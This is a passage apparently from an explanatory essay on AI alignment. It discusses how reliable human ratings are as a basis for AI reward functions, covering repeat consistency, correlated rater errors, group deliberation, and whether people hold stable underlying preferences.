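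Haste doesn't seem to cause the instability. On the divisive pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and their answers were least stable when the two patients seemed about equally deserving. A few more seconds of thought evidently don't settle a close choice, although the study didn't test longer deliberation or discussion.

Engineers should measure repeat consistency separately in each region, since guessing in region B would barely lower the average over the whole rated set.

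### Why consistency is not correctness

If a right answer exists and operators reverse themselves on 20% of repeated comparisons, they are wrong at least 10% of the time on average, because one answer in each reversed pair is wrong. But we can't infer an error rate from perfect consistency. The evaluator in the CUDA example can give each log the same rating every time, and anyone with the same beliefs will agree, yet all of them overrate the hidden failure.

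Adding raters helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If five people were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average. The majority was right only 80.6% of the time, evidently because many raters were wrong about the same sentences.

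Deliberation has the same weakness. Operators who agree on a plan after discussing it may have pooled their knowledge, or they may have deferred to the most confident person. Private ratings collected before and after the discussion show how far opinions moved, but the engineers still need cases with known outcomes to find out whether the discussion made the ratings more accurate.

### Whether there is a preference to find

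Jain and colleagues are fairly optimistic about using AI assistance to extend human judgment. They also expect people to remain necessary, because values change and an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. Lang and Forré assume that a person has fixed underlying values, even if the person can't fully state them. On this view, an unreliable rating is a distorted measurement of those values, and better information can reduce the distortion.

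Boerstler and colleagues question whether a person's judgments always reveal a real preference. They imagine a doctor who favors equal distribution of medical resources one day and efficiency the next, and say we wouldn't know "which policy the doctor really prefers, if either." This doubt is greater for distant futures, which may change the values of the people who live in them.

Engineers could investigate this by giving several groups the same facts in different orders, with different descriptions and different AI assistants. If the groups reach the same answers, that is evidence of a preference that reflection can uncover, although a bias common to all the assistants could produce the same result. If their answers keep depending on these differences, there may be no single true reward $r^*$ in that region. Coverage as defined earlier would then be meaningless there, and collecting more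 ratings wouldn't change that.

The engineers can still make a narrower check by collecting the reward functions that well-informed groups continue to defend and seeing whether any of them scores a plan as catastrophic. People who will never agree on whether hospitals or homes should lose power first may all reject a plan that leaves both without power for a year.
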